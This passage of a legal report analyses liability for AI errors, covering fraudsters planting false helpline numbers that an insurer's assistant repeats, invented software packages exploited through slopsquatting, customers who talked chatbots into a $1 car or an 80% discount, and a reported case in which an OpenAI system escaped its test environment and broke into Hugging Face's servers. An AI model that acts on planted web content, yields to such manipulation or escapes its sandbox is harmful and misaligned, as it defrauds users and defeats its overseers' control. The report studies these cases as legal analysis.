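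The rule has an exception for a crime that was the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a customer's front door unlocked and a thief walked in. The Court of Appeal held that the theft did not release the decorator, because leaving the door unlocked was careless only because a thief might enter. Otherwise the duty to lock the door would have been worthless. *Lamb* is different because the main reason to take care with a water main is to prevent flooding, not to keep out squatters.

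*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* gives some idea of how far the exception extends. Lord Reid thought that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely to happen". He found that test met because the young offenders were on an island and needed a boat to escape. Lord Diplock held that the duty was owed only to people with property nearby that the escapers might steal or damage while getting away. On his view, a householder they burgled a month later in another county would have had no claim.

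The policyholder's $100,000 is like the yacht, because the fraudster took it during the call that the false number led to. The insurer would have a better argument about later losses. If the fraudster also learned the policyholder's date of birth and used it two years later to take out a loan in their name, that crime would be much further from the reason for checking the number.

Lord Reid's test is hard to reconcile with *Stansbie*, since a thief was not very likely to try that door while the decorator was out. Perhaps the third party's act must be very likely only when the defendant had to be careful for some other reason. On that view, it didn't matter that a theft was improbable, because the decorator's duty was to guard against thieves.

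The Restatement (Third) of Torts sets out the exception in two sections. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's improper conduct. Under section 34, when an independent act also caused the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. A judge applying these sections to the hotline would ask why a reasonable insurer checks telephone numbers. The fraudster's crime does not release the insurer if preventing fraud is one of the reasons, but it does if the only reason is to spare customers a wasted call.

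These sections belong to a volume on physical and emotional harm, so they apply to the policyholder's lost money only by analogy. But American judges have reasoned in a similar way about data theft. In 2017 hackers stole personal data about some 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. When consumers sued for negligence, Equifax argued that the hackers' crime broke the chain of causation. In 2019 a federal judge in Atlanta refused to dismiss the negligence claims on that ground, because the consumers alleged that Equifax had ignored a foreseeable risk of hacking. Equifax settled, so the question never went to trial.

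This question overlaps with the earlier one about whether the insurer's duty covered losses to thieves. If a court accepts that people ask for an official number partly to avoid impostors, it will probably decide both questions for the policyholder.

### Misuse and autonomous acts in the UK Legal Statement

The Legal Statement treats misuse of an AI system differently from the system's own autonomous acts. A defendant is generally not liable for a bad actor's misuse, with exceptions mainly for obviously dangerous systems and misuse that the defendant should have prevented. For autonomous acts, Pinsent Masons quote the Statement as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for the resulting harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how closely the defendant supervised it or should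 have done.

The Statement's comparison with a knife manufacturer is partly about causation. As Freshfields explain, the criminal's independent decision to misuse the knife will probably break the chain. (EU product liability law gives producers less protection when a third party's act contributes to the harm.)

The comparison works well if a fraudster uses the insurer's assistant as a tool, for example by asking it to draft a letter in the insurer's style and then posting the letter to strangers. The fraudster chooses and deceives the victims, while the insurer has only supplied something useful that a criminal abused.

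The comparison with a knife manufacturer fits the hotline poorly, because the insurer itself gave the policyholder the false number. The policyholder never saw the fraudster's web page and trusted the number because it came from the insurer. A better comparison is a hotel receptionist who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room without asking for identification. Only the stranger intends to steal, but preventing theft is a main reason for checking identification. The insurer also had more control than a knife manufacturer, which no longer has the knife when the crime happens. The insurer could have stopped the false answer at any moment before the policyholder read it.

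A planted number could count as either misuse or an autonomous act. The fraudster manipulated the assistant, which suggests misuse. But the assistant selected the number from the web and presented it as fact without anyone deciding to show it to this policyholder, which suggests an autonomous act. The classification may not matter much, because either way the insurer's liability largely depends on whether it should have expected false numbers. The insurer could have prevented the misuse with its own directory, and it would be liable for an autonomous act unless answers of this kind were unforeseeable.

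Freshfields observe that an AI system's autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, and a human's free decision often breaks the chain of causation. But the victim can then sue that human, whereas nobody can sue an AI system. In its reply to the draft Statement, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) raised a similar worry that injured people would be left without redress if a system's learning of new principles broke the chain.

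Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's autonomy can already protect the people behind it from liability. In their example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and the system, on its own initiative, launches other AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is hard to prove that the user caused or foresaw the copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts study how the system behaved, including its safety design, and trace the harm to the choices of the people who built and used it.

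Their example mainly concerns copyright, where the legal tests are different. The insurer would also find it harder than the user in that example to avoid liability by pointing to the system's autonomy, because it had given the assistant a narrow job, knew that customers would act on the answers, and had the right number on file.

### Invented software packages and web addresses

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), disinfectant had seeped into two patients' anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers, paralysing them. Their claims failed because the hospital could not have known of that danger at the time of the accident in 1947. What an institution should foresee about AI errors therefore depends partly on what researchers and journalists had already published.

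The most detailed measurements come from software. Programmers use *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. AI systems sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack known as *slopsquatting*, someone registers one of these names and attaches harmful code to it, so that anyone who follows the recommendation installs that code.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the latest version, from November 2026, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries.

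Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named by the five models did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one such name. The openly available DeepSeek model did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap of 2024 had disappeared among these leading models. Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct references to real packages as errors.

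The five models had 104 invented names in common, so many of the mistakes were predictable. Within roughly six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and at least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov's list of the shared names had become public by accident. People registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones, but the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect from publication.

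If a company generates 10,000 answers with similar models and prompts, about 215 to 339 will contain an invented package name. If the names that people register are typical of the rest, about two to four of those answers will contain a name that someone registers within six months. Most of those registrations may be harmless. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the packages. The study shows a measurable risk and at least one hostile registration, but it records no victim or loss. It also leaves out AI agents that look up information as they work, and these agents might avoid the problem.

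A company that uses such code without checking it resembles the decorator more than the knife manufacturer, because attackers are a main reason to check where software comes from. But the company may be able to dispute factual causation. Once an attacker has registered an invented package name, checking that the package exists will no longer reveal the problem. The victim would have to show that reasonable care required a better check, such as finding out who published the package and when.

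The evidence on invented web addresses is thinner. In 2025 the security firm Netcraft asked OpenAI models where to log in to 50 brands. About a third of the domains in the answers did not belong to the brand. Most of those were unregistered or inactive, so a stranger might have been able to take some of them over and use them for fraud, but the test did not show that anyone had suffered a loss.

Chatbots also send shoppers to real scam sites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi using 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the shopper away. This test also did not measure losses.

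### Fraudulent telephone numbers

Telephone numbers are closer to the insurer's case, and there are reports of real victims. The security company Aurascape (2025) found that an AI assistant gave a scam call centre's number as the official Emirates reservations line. The same number appeared in an answer about booking with British Airways. Aurascape documented false answers but no losses. Gizmodo, reporting on the findings, pointed out that con artists had already been planting false customer service numbers in Google Search for years. An institution therefore cannot easily argue that nobody could have expected this kind of fraud.

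Some wrong numbers do not lead to a fraudster. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a marketing agency's test of seven models with 178 questions about brands. Only 64% of the numbers matched the brand's customer service page, but some of the others may have been out of date. The overall figure is also hard to reconcile with the agency's statement that the least accurate model scored 68%. The test shows that wrong numbers are common, but it provides little evidence of how often callers reach a criminal.

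Some records mention losses. OECD's August 2025 incident database entry, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud*, states that scammers exploited Google's and OpenAI's systems to display false customer service numbers and defrauded users who trusted them. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Couch-Friedman, who helps travellers in disputes with companies, regularly works with people who lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended. She writes that banks and card companies sometimes cover the loss but are refunding customers less often. Her account is good evidence that people lose money this way, but it doesn't show how many got the number from an AI answer rather than an ordinary search result.

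Globes gives no total for losses in the Israeli researchers' study either, but it reports that the call centres offered to help with ordinary requests and charged far more than the official rates. When the researchers contacted security teams at some of the affected companies, most replied that the problem was not their responsibility because their own systems had not been breached.

That reply would be a poor defence for a company whose own assistant later gave out one of the numbers. The researchers' warning would be direct evidence that the company knew of the risk. By late 2026, even an insurer that had received no such warning would struggle to call the hotline fraud unforeseeable. An insurer facing a claim over a call in early 2023 would have a better argument, because there was much less evidence then that AI systems repeated planted numbers.

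None of this research measures how often customers who use a company's own assistant reach a fraudster, so the insurer can argue that the risk was too small to justify a check. But if a court finds that the risk of fraud would have led a reasonable insurer to check the number, the insurer can't then escape liability by arguing that such fraud is rare.

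## What the exploiter owes, and when an exploited bargain stands

The fraudster in the hotline case is most to blame, and the policyholder's strongest claim is against the fraudster. In practice that claim is probably worthless, because the fraudster has disappeared. A customer who takes advantage of an AI system's mistaken offer is much easier to find, but may not have lied or broken any law.

### Deceit

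The policyholder can sue the fraudster for *deceit*, which American lawyers call fraud. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), an English claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement, knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true. The defendant must have intended the claimant to act on it, and the claimant must have lost money by doing so. The fraudster pretended to work for the insurer on the phone, so the policyholder can prove all this without mentioning the assistant.

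A policyholder who sues in deceit avoids most of the difficulties of a negligence claim. They don't need to establish a duty of care, and they can recover purely financial loss. Damages cover all the loss that flows directly from the lie, whether or not it was foreseeable. The fraudster also can't argue that the policyholder should have looked up the number on the policy document. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the House of Lords held that a victim's carelessness does not reduce damages for deceit.

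The insurer and the vendor can sue for deceit only if they acted on a lie themselves and lost money. The insurer could sue if someone invented a burglary and the insurer's claims software paid out. Under English law, a person can deceive a machine. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), a company obtained discounted cars by entering a code reserved for members of a pilots' association into Renault's ordering system. The High Court held that this could be deceit even if no human had read the orders.

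### Recovering the money

*Restitution* makes a defendant give up a gain, whereas damages compensate the claimant for a loss. The policyholder can reclaim the $100,000 from the fraudster and may be able to trace it into a bank account or something the fraudster bought with it. Tracing helps if the fraudster is insolvent, because a claimant who can identify their own money usually comes ahead of ordinary creditors. The insurer can reclaim only money that the insurer itself paid.

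Restitution also helps an institution whose AI system overpays someone. Suppose the insurer's claims software reads a $500 claim as $5,000, and the customer notices but says nothing. The customer has not lied, but must still repay $4,500. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), a life insurer paid out on a policy after forgetting that it had lapsed. The court held that the insurer could recover the money if it had truly forgotten, however careless it had been.

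Citibank made a similar but much larger mistake in August 2020. It meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed them the money anyway. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for Citibank, because the debt was not yet due and the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked questions.

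A recipient who honestly spends the money before learning of the mistake may have a defence called *change of position*, but someone who noticed the error and kept quiet cannot use it.

### Unauthorised access to computers

If an exploiter broke into a computer system, people who suffered loss as a result may also be able to sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They must usually show that investigating and repairing the damage cost at least $5,000 within a year. The insurer or the vendor could bring this claim if a hacker had inserted the false number into the assistant's settings. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates criminal offences but gives victims no separate right to damages.

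Neither Act fits the hotline fraud well, because the fraudster never entered the insurer's system. They put false text on a public web page and waited for the assistant to read it.

A customer who manipulates a public chatbot is probably outside the American Act too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his motive. A shop that invites the public to chat has likewise authorised the customer to use the chatbot. Tricking the chatbot into revealing other customers' records would be closer to unauthorised access.

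Exploiters are still responsible when they act through an AI agent. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held that a person who directs an agent into a password-protected website is responsible for the access.

### Why victims sue someone else

A judgment against the fraudster is useful only if the policyholder can collect it. English courts can freeze the bank accounts of unidentified fraudsters, but the money is often gone by then. The insurer has a known address, assets and probably liability insurance. The policyholder doesn't have to sue the fraudster first, although in some places the fraudster's share of the blame may reduce what the insurer pays.

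The position is different when a customer accepts a mistaken offer. The institution knows who the customer is and often still has the goods. The dispute is then about whether it must honour the bargain.

### Unilateral mistake

A contract generally depends on what the parties said and did, not on what they privately intended. A shop that offers a printer for $66 usually cannot get out of the sale just by proving that it meant to charge more. *Unilateral mistake* is an exception that applies when one party is mistaken about a term of the contract and the other knows it.

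In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant a price per piece. The negotiations had all been about prices per piece, so the buyer must have realised the mistake and could not enforce the contract. The rule also covers automated sales. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website advertised printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the website confirmed the orders automatically. The Singapore Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing about it.

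The mistake must concern a term, such as the price, and not just a party's reason for agreeing. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) illustrates this with *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case about payment for a ship's delay. One company's employee agreed to a settlement after getting the date of unloading wrong by 11 days. The other company's employee noticed and said nothing. The settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

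This distinction can be expensive for an institution that relies on unchecked AI output. Suppose an insurer is settling a garage's bill for storing a car. Its AI system misreads 60 days of storage in the file as 90, so the insurer offers $9,000 instead of $6,000. *Statoil* suggests that the garage can keep the $9,000 even if it notices the error and silently accepts. The result would be different if the garage had supplied the wrong figure, or if the insurer had decided on $6,000 and the system had typed $9,000 into the offer.

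American law can protect the mistaken party more. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The dealer had not checked the advertisement. Although the buyer had not known of the error, the California Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale because enforcing the price would have been unconscionable.

### Quoine v B2C2

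*Quoine* concerned contracts that computer programs made with no human present. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main *market-maker*, meaning it constantly placed buy and sell orders so that customers had someone to trade with. B2C2 traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program. The program could no longer get prices from elsewhere and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days, the orders already on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

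B2C2's software normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback selling price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. With hardly any other sellers left, the exchange bought from B2C2 in 13 trades, paying about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because the exchange's terms said that completed trades were irreversible.

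The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four to one. The majority held that there was no mistake about a term, because both sides' programs had worked as their programmers intended. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly. The majority compared the customers to someone who accepts an offer because of a third party's lie that the person making the offer doesn't know about. A company that accepts a bad price because its vendor's AI tool misreported the market would be in much the same position.

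The majority also considered what would have happened if the mistake had been about a term of the contract. B2C2's software always produced the same output from the same input, so they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of such mistakes. They would also have counted anything B2C2 learned between the programming and the trades.

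The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The judge also found that Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely, had not considered in any detail how one might happen, and knew nothing of Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority accepted these findings, so the contracts stood. The claim for restitution also failed, because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. The court left the amount of damages for later.

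Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was easy, because Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had recognised at once as the result of an error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Lord Mance wrote, and traders had not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produced. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any third party.

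The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards. The parties had chosen to trade automatically, without keeping a right to review each contract.

The majority's test gives automated traders more certainty, but it is very hard for a mistaken party to meet, because a programmer can almost always imagine some honest reason why someone might accept a strange price. B2C2 also didn't know of the error when the trades took place, so it wasn't an exploiter then. It knew by the time it demanded the bitcoin, but under the majority's approach, knowledge gained after the trades didn't matter.

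Quoine might have avoided liability with a better contract. A risk statement on its website said that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of the statement to make it part of their agreement.

### Offers made by learned models

The majority framed their test for *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model can be deterministic in this sense if its operator turns off random variation, but its programmers still have not chosen each answer. Nobody could explain a chatbot's offer of a car for $1 the way Boonen could explain why he picked 10 bitcoin.

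The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes Yeo's proposal to adapt agency law by treating the programmer as the principal and the AI system as the agent. Agency law often attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but a court would first have to decide what it means for a model to know something. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rules on contracts between AI agents as unsettled.

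The problem is smaller when a model makes the offer and a human accepts it. A court then has to decide whether the human knew of the mistake, and it can look at the messages they typed. The customer might cite *Quoine* and argue that the institution chose to let software make its contracts. But the programs in *Quoine* followed their instructions. A chatbot that sells a car for $1 has departed from the dealer's price list, so its case is closer to that of the S$66 printers.

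Deciding whether the contract stands is harder when the buyer uses a model too. Suppose a shopper's AI agent finds a $3,000 printer on sale for $60 and orders 100. If the shopper told the agent to look for pricing errors, the shopper set out to profit from mistakes and would probably lose even under the majority's test. If the shopper asked only for cheap printers and was asleep when the agent placed the order, no human knew of the error. The majority's approach might let the contract stand, while Lord Mance's would probably let the shop cancel it. If the agent's log contained a note that the price looked wrong, a court would have to decide whether to treat the shopper as having known that.

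### Customers who talk a chatbot into a bargain

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer did not supply the car, and no lawsuit followed. If he had sued, Bakke would have had little chance of winning, because he had dictated the terms and knew that no dealer would sell a new car for that price.

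A small British shop had a more serious dispute in February 2026. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%. The chatbot produced a coupon code, but the checkout rejected it. The customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order, and dev.ua reports that the customer threatened to sue and that the owner later said he had refunded the money.

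The customer would probably have lost. An hour of bargaining suggests they knew the shop had never meant to offer 80% off, and the rejected code was a further warning. Apparent authority would not help them, because it protects only people who reasonably believe the chatbot is entitled to make the promise. If the customer had lied to the chatbot, for example by saying a manager had approved the discount, the shop could also have cancelled for misrepresentation.

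A smaller discount would be harder to undo. Shops sometimes offer 25% off, so a customer who bargained for that could plausibly say they thought the offer was genuine. Skilful bargaining alone is not evidence of a mistake.

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a customer who manipulated a chatbot into a bargain. The closest decision is the Hangzhou ruling that an AI system cannot make binding promises. In that case, City News Service reports, the chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan in compensation.

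The Hangzhou court's reasoning would go too far if courts applied it to every automated sale. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically, even before the insurers knew about them. The owner's intention to sell through the machine was enough to bind the owner, and the same could be true of a shop that lets its chatbot take orders.

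### Customers who do not notice the mistake

A customer who honestly believes an offer is genuine is in a much better position. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli agreed to sell his BMW back to a Toronto dealership for $27,162.79. He thought "Quinn", the AI chatbot he was corresponding with, was an employee. The dealership refused to pay, saying the price was a $7,000 mistake. Carscoops reports that the dealership honoured the offer after media attention.

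Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, contrasts this with the $1 Tahoe. Giacomelli had not manipulated the chatbot, and the price was high but believable. Under the rule in *Hartog*, the dealership would have had to prove that he knew the price was wrong. The dealership might have had a better chance in California, because the error was about a third of the price it said it had intended, roughly the same proportion as in *Donovan*.

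An honest customer may also have a claim for negligent misstatement, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. Someone who knew the chatbot was wrong cannot make that claim, because they did not reasonably rely on its answer.

The relevant time for judging the customer's knowledge is when the contract is made. If someone innocently orders one printer at a mistaken price and discovers the error that evening, the order usually stands under the majority's approach in *Quoine*. If they then order 100 more, the shop can refuse to deliver them.

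## When the AI vendor is liable

The policyholder may want to sue the vendor as well as the insurer, because the insurer might be insolvent or might prove that it took reasonable care. Without a contract with the vendor, the policyholder needs a claim in negligence, under product liability law or under some other statute.

### Narrow tools and general models

A sick traveller who reached hospital too late because the assistant gave a false emergency number could sue the vendor under *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Purely financial loss is harder to recover, because in England the policyholder would normally have to show that the vendor assumed responsibility to them.

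In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a couple opened a health food shop under a franchise after the franchise company gave them careless profit forecasts. After the shop failed and the company ceased to exist, they sued its managing director because he had supplied much of the expertise behind the business. The House of Lords held that he owed them no duty, because he had never led them to think that he was taking personal responsibility. The vendor is in a similar position if it supplied the expertise but only the insurer's name appeared beside the answer.

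Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts may be more helpful in the United States, because it covers people if the supplier of information knew that the recipient meant to use it to guide them. A vendor that sells assistants for insurers' websites knows that insurers will use the answers to guide policyholders. The vendor would reply that it supplied software and the insurer supplied the information.

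On either approach, the supplier of a narrow tool is more exposed to liability than the developer of a general model. Suppose a vendor sells assistants only for insurers' claims pages and builds them on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor knows who will use its assistant, what they will ask and what a false phone number could cost them. It can test how the assistant answers common questions about contact details, and it can restrict the assistant to the insurer's own pages.

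The model's developer may never have heard of the insurer. The model also writes poems, translates letters and corrects code, and the developer cannot test every use that other businesses find for it. Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability therefore applies much more to the developer than to the vendor. The developer can also argue that it reasonably left the vendor to adapt the model for insurance.

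This argument gets weaker as the developer learns more. A developer that receives documented reports of its model repeating planted helpline numbers knows of a specific danger, and may be able to address it at a lower cost than anyone else. A $2 million filter that protects 5,000 businesses costs $400 per business. Under the Hand formula, omitting the filter could be negligent even if no single business could have justified the full cost. The claimant would still have to establish that the developer owed them a duty.

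### California's suit against OpenAI

California is suing OpenAI, a developer of general-purpose AI, over what its own AI agents did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In July, an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

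Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on that lack of safeguards (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

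That reply could count against OpenAI if a court has to decide whether the attack was foreseeable. If the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack. But these are allegations in a case that was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and no court had tested them.

Even a victory for California would help the policyholder only indirectly. The state is suing for public nuisance and deception, and Boone reports that it wants a court to change OpenAI's risky practices and take any profits from them. California does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was both the vendor and the institution. A vendor that supplies an assistant to an insurer has less control over what happens next.

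### Products and information in American law

American law also imposes strict liability for defects, but only if the thing sold is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one. They have also had trouble classifying physical objects that are dangerous only because the information in them is wrong.

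Aeronautical charts are the main example of information that counts as a product. The publisher Jeppesen turned the government's written landing procedures into charts for pilots. Its chart for Las Vegas showed the approach from above and from the side, and the two views appeared to have the same scale but did not. A plane crashed, and in *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the chart was defective.

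In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen had correctly copied a faulty government procedure, and a plane following it flew into a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska. The same appeals court held that Jeppesen could still be strictly liable, because it had converted the government's text into its own product. A court might likewise reject a vendor's argument that its assistant had only repeated a number from somebody else's web page.

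The court limited publishers' liability in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher ordinarily has no duty to check them. It worried that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories.

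The judges compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The assistant resembles both the book and the chart. It answers in words, as a book does, but a customer who asks it for a telephone number wants something to use at once, as a pilot reading a chart does.

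In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled for the supplier of an algorithm. New Jersey judges used a risk score to help them decide which defendants to release before trial. A man they had released allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers a few days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the score. The court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because it was not sold commercially and resembled information and guidance more than a physical object. A commercial vendor could not use the first of these reasons. The case is close to the subject of this report because an institution relied on a system's output and somebody else did the harm.

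### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of the app Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had allegedly become obsessed with the app's chatbots. The companies argued, among other things, that the app was a service.

Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for her complaints about ideas or expressions in it. The design complaints included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may ultimately have harmed the boy, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them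 possible. She cited an earlier Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product in a claim that its design had distracted a driver.

Conway also allowed the negligence claim. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk they can control, and Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of the dangers when they released the app.

The claim against Google matters to companies whose models other vendors build into their products. A component supplier is generally not liable for a finished product merely because the product contains its component. It may be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and customised computing services that Character Technologies could not have done without, and Conway held that this was enough for the claim to proceed.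 She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia's case, sees this as a way to hold companies liable when they provide money and infrastructure for a partner's harmful product. A developer that only sells access to its model on standard terms would have a better defence.

The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Soon after the ruling, the law professor Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may offer claimants "false hope".

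After *Garcia*, a claimant should complain about how the assistant works, for example that it takes telephone numbers from any web page and presents them as the insurer's own. A complaint that the number was false sounds like a complaint about information. Describing the design also points to an alternative, which is to take numbers only from the insurer's directory. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a claimant who alleges a design defect must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so design claims are closer to negligence than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

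The traveller who reached hospital too late could bring such a claim, but the policyholder who lost $100,000 probably could not. American product liability law covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and money sent to a fraudster is neither.

### Warnings to users

Almost every vendor warns that its system makes mistakes, and a Georgia court gave such warnings considerable weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights foundation, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

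Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters's claim against OpenAI failed for three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things and realised within 90 minutes that it had done so. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

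Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Judge Tracie Cason rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert to dispute this. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard itself, so smaller developers may find that standard harder to meet.

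The policyholder's case is stronger on each point. They believed the number, they lost money, and they may never have seen the vendor's warning, which was probably in a contract or manual that only the insurer received. They could also name the precaution that the vendor left out. *Walters* is a trial court's defamation decision, so it would not bind a court hearing a negligence claim, but that court could easily apply its reasoning about fault. A claimant who proves only that the assistant sometimes hallucinates is likely to lose.

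### Warning the institution instead of the victim

A supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn by warning the business between it and the victim. American courts have developed this idea most fully for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks and decides what to prescribe.

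In a similar English case, *Holmes v Ashford* (1950), a hair dye manufacturer warned hairdressers that the dye could harm some people's skin and told them to test it on each customer first. A hairdresser read the warning and ignored it, and the customer developed dermatitis. The Court of Appeal held that the manufacturer had done enough by warning the hairdresser.

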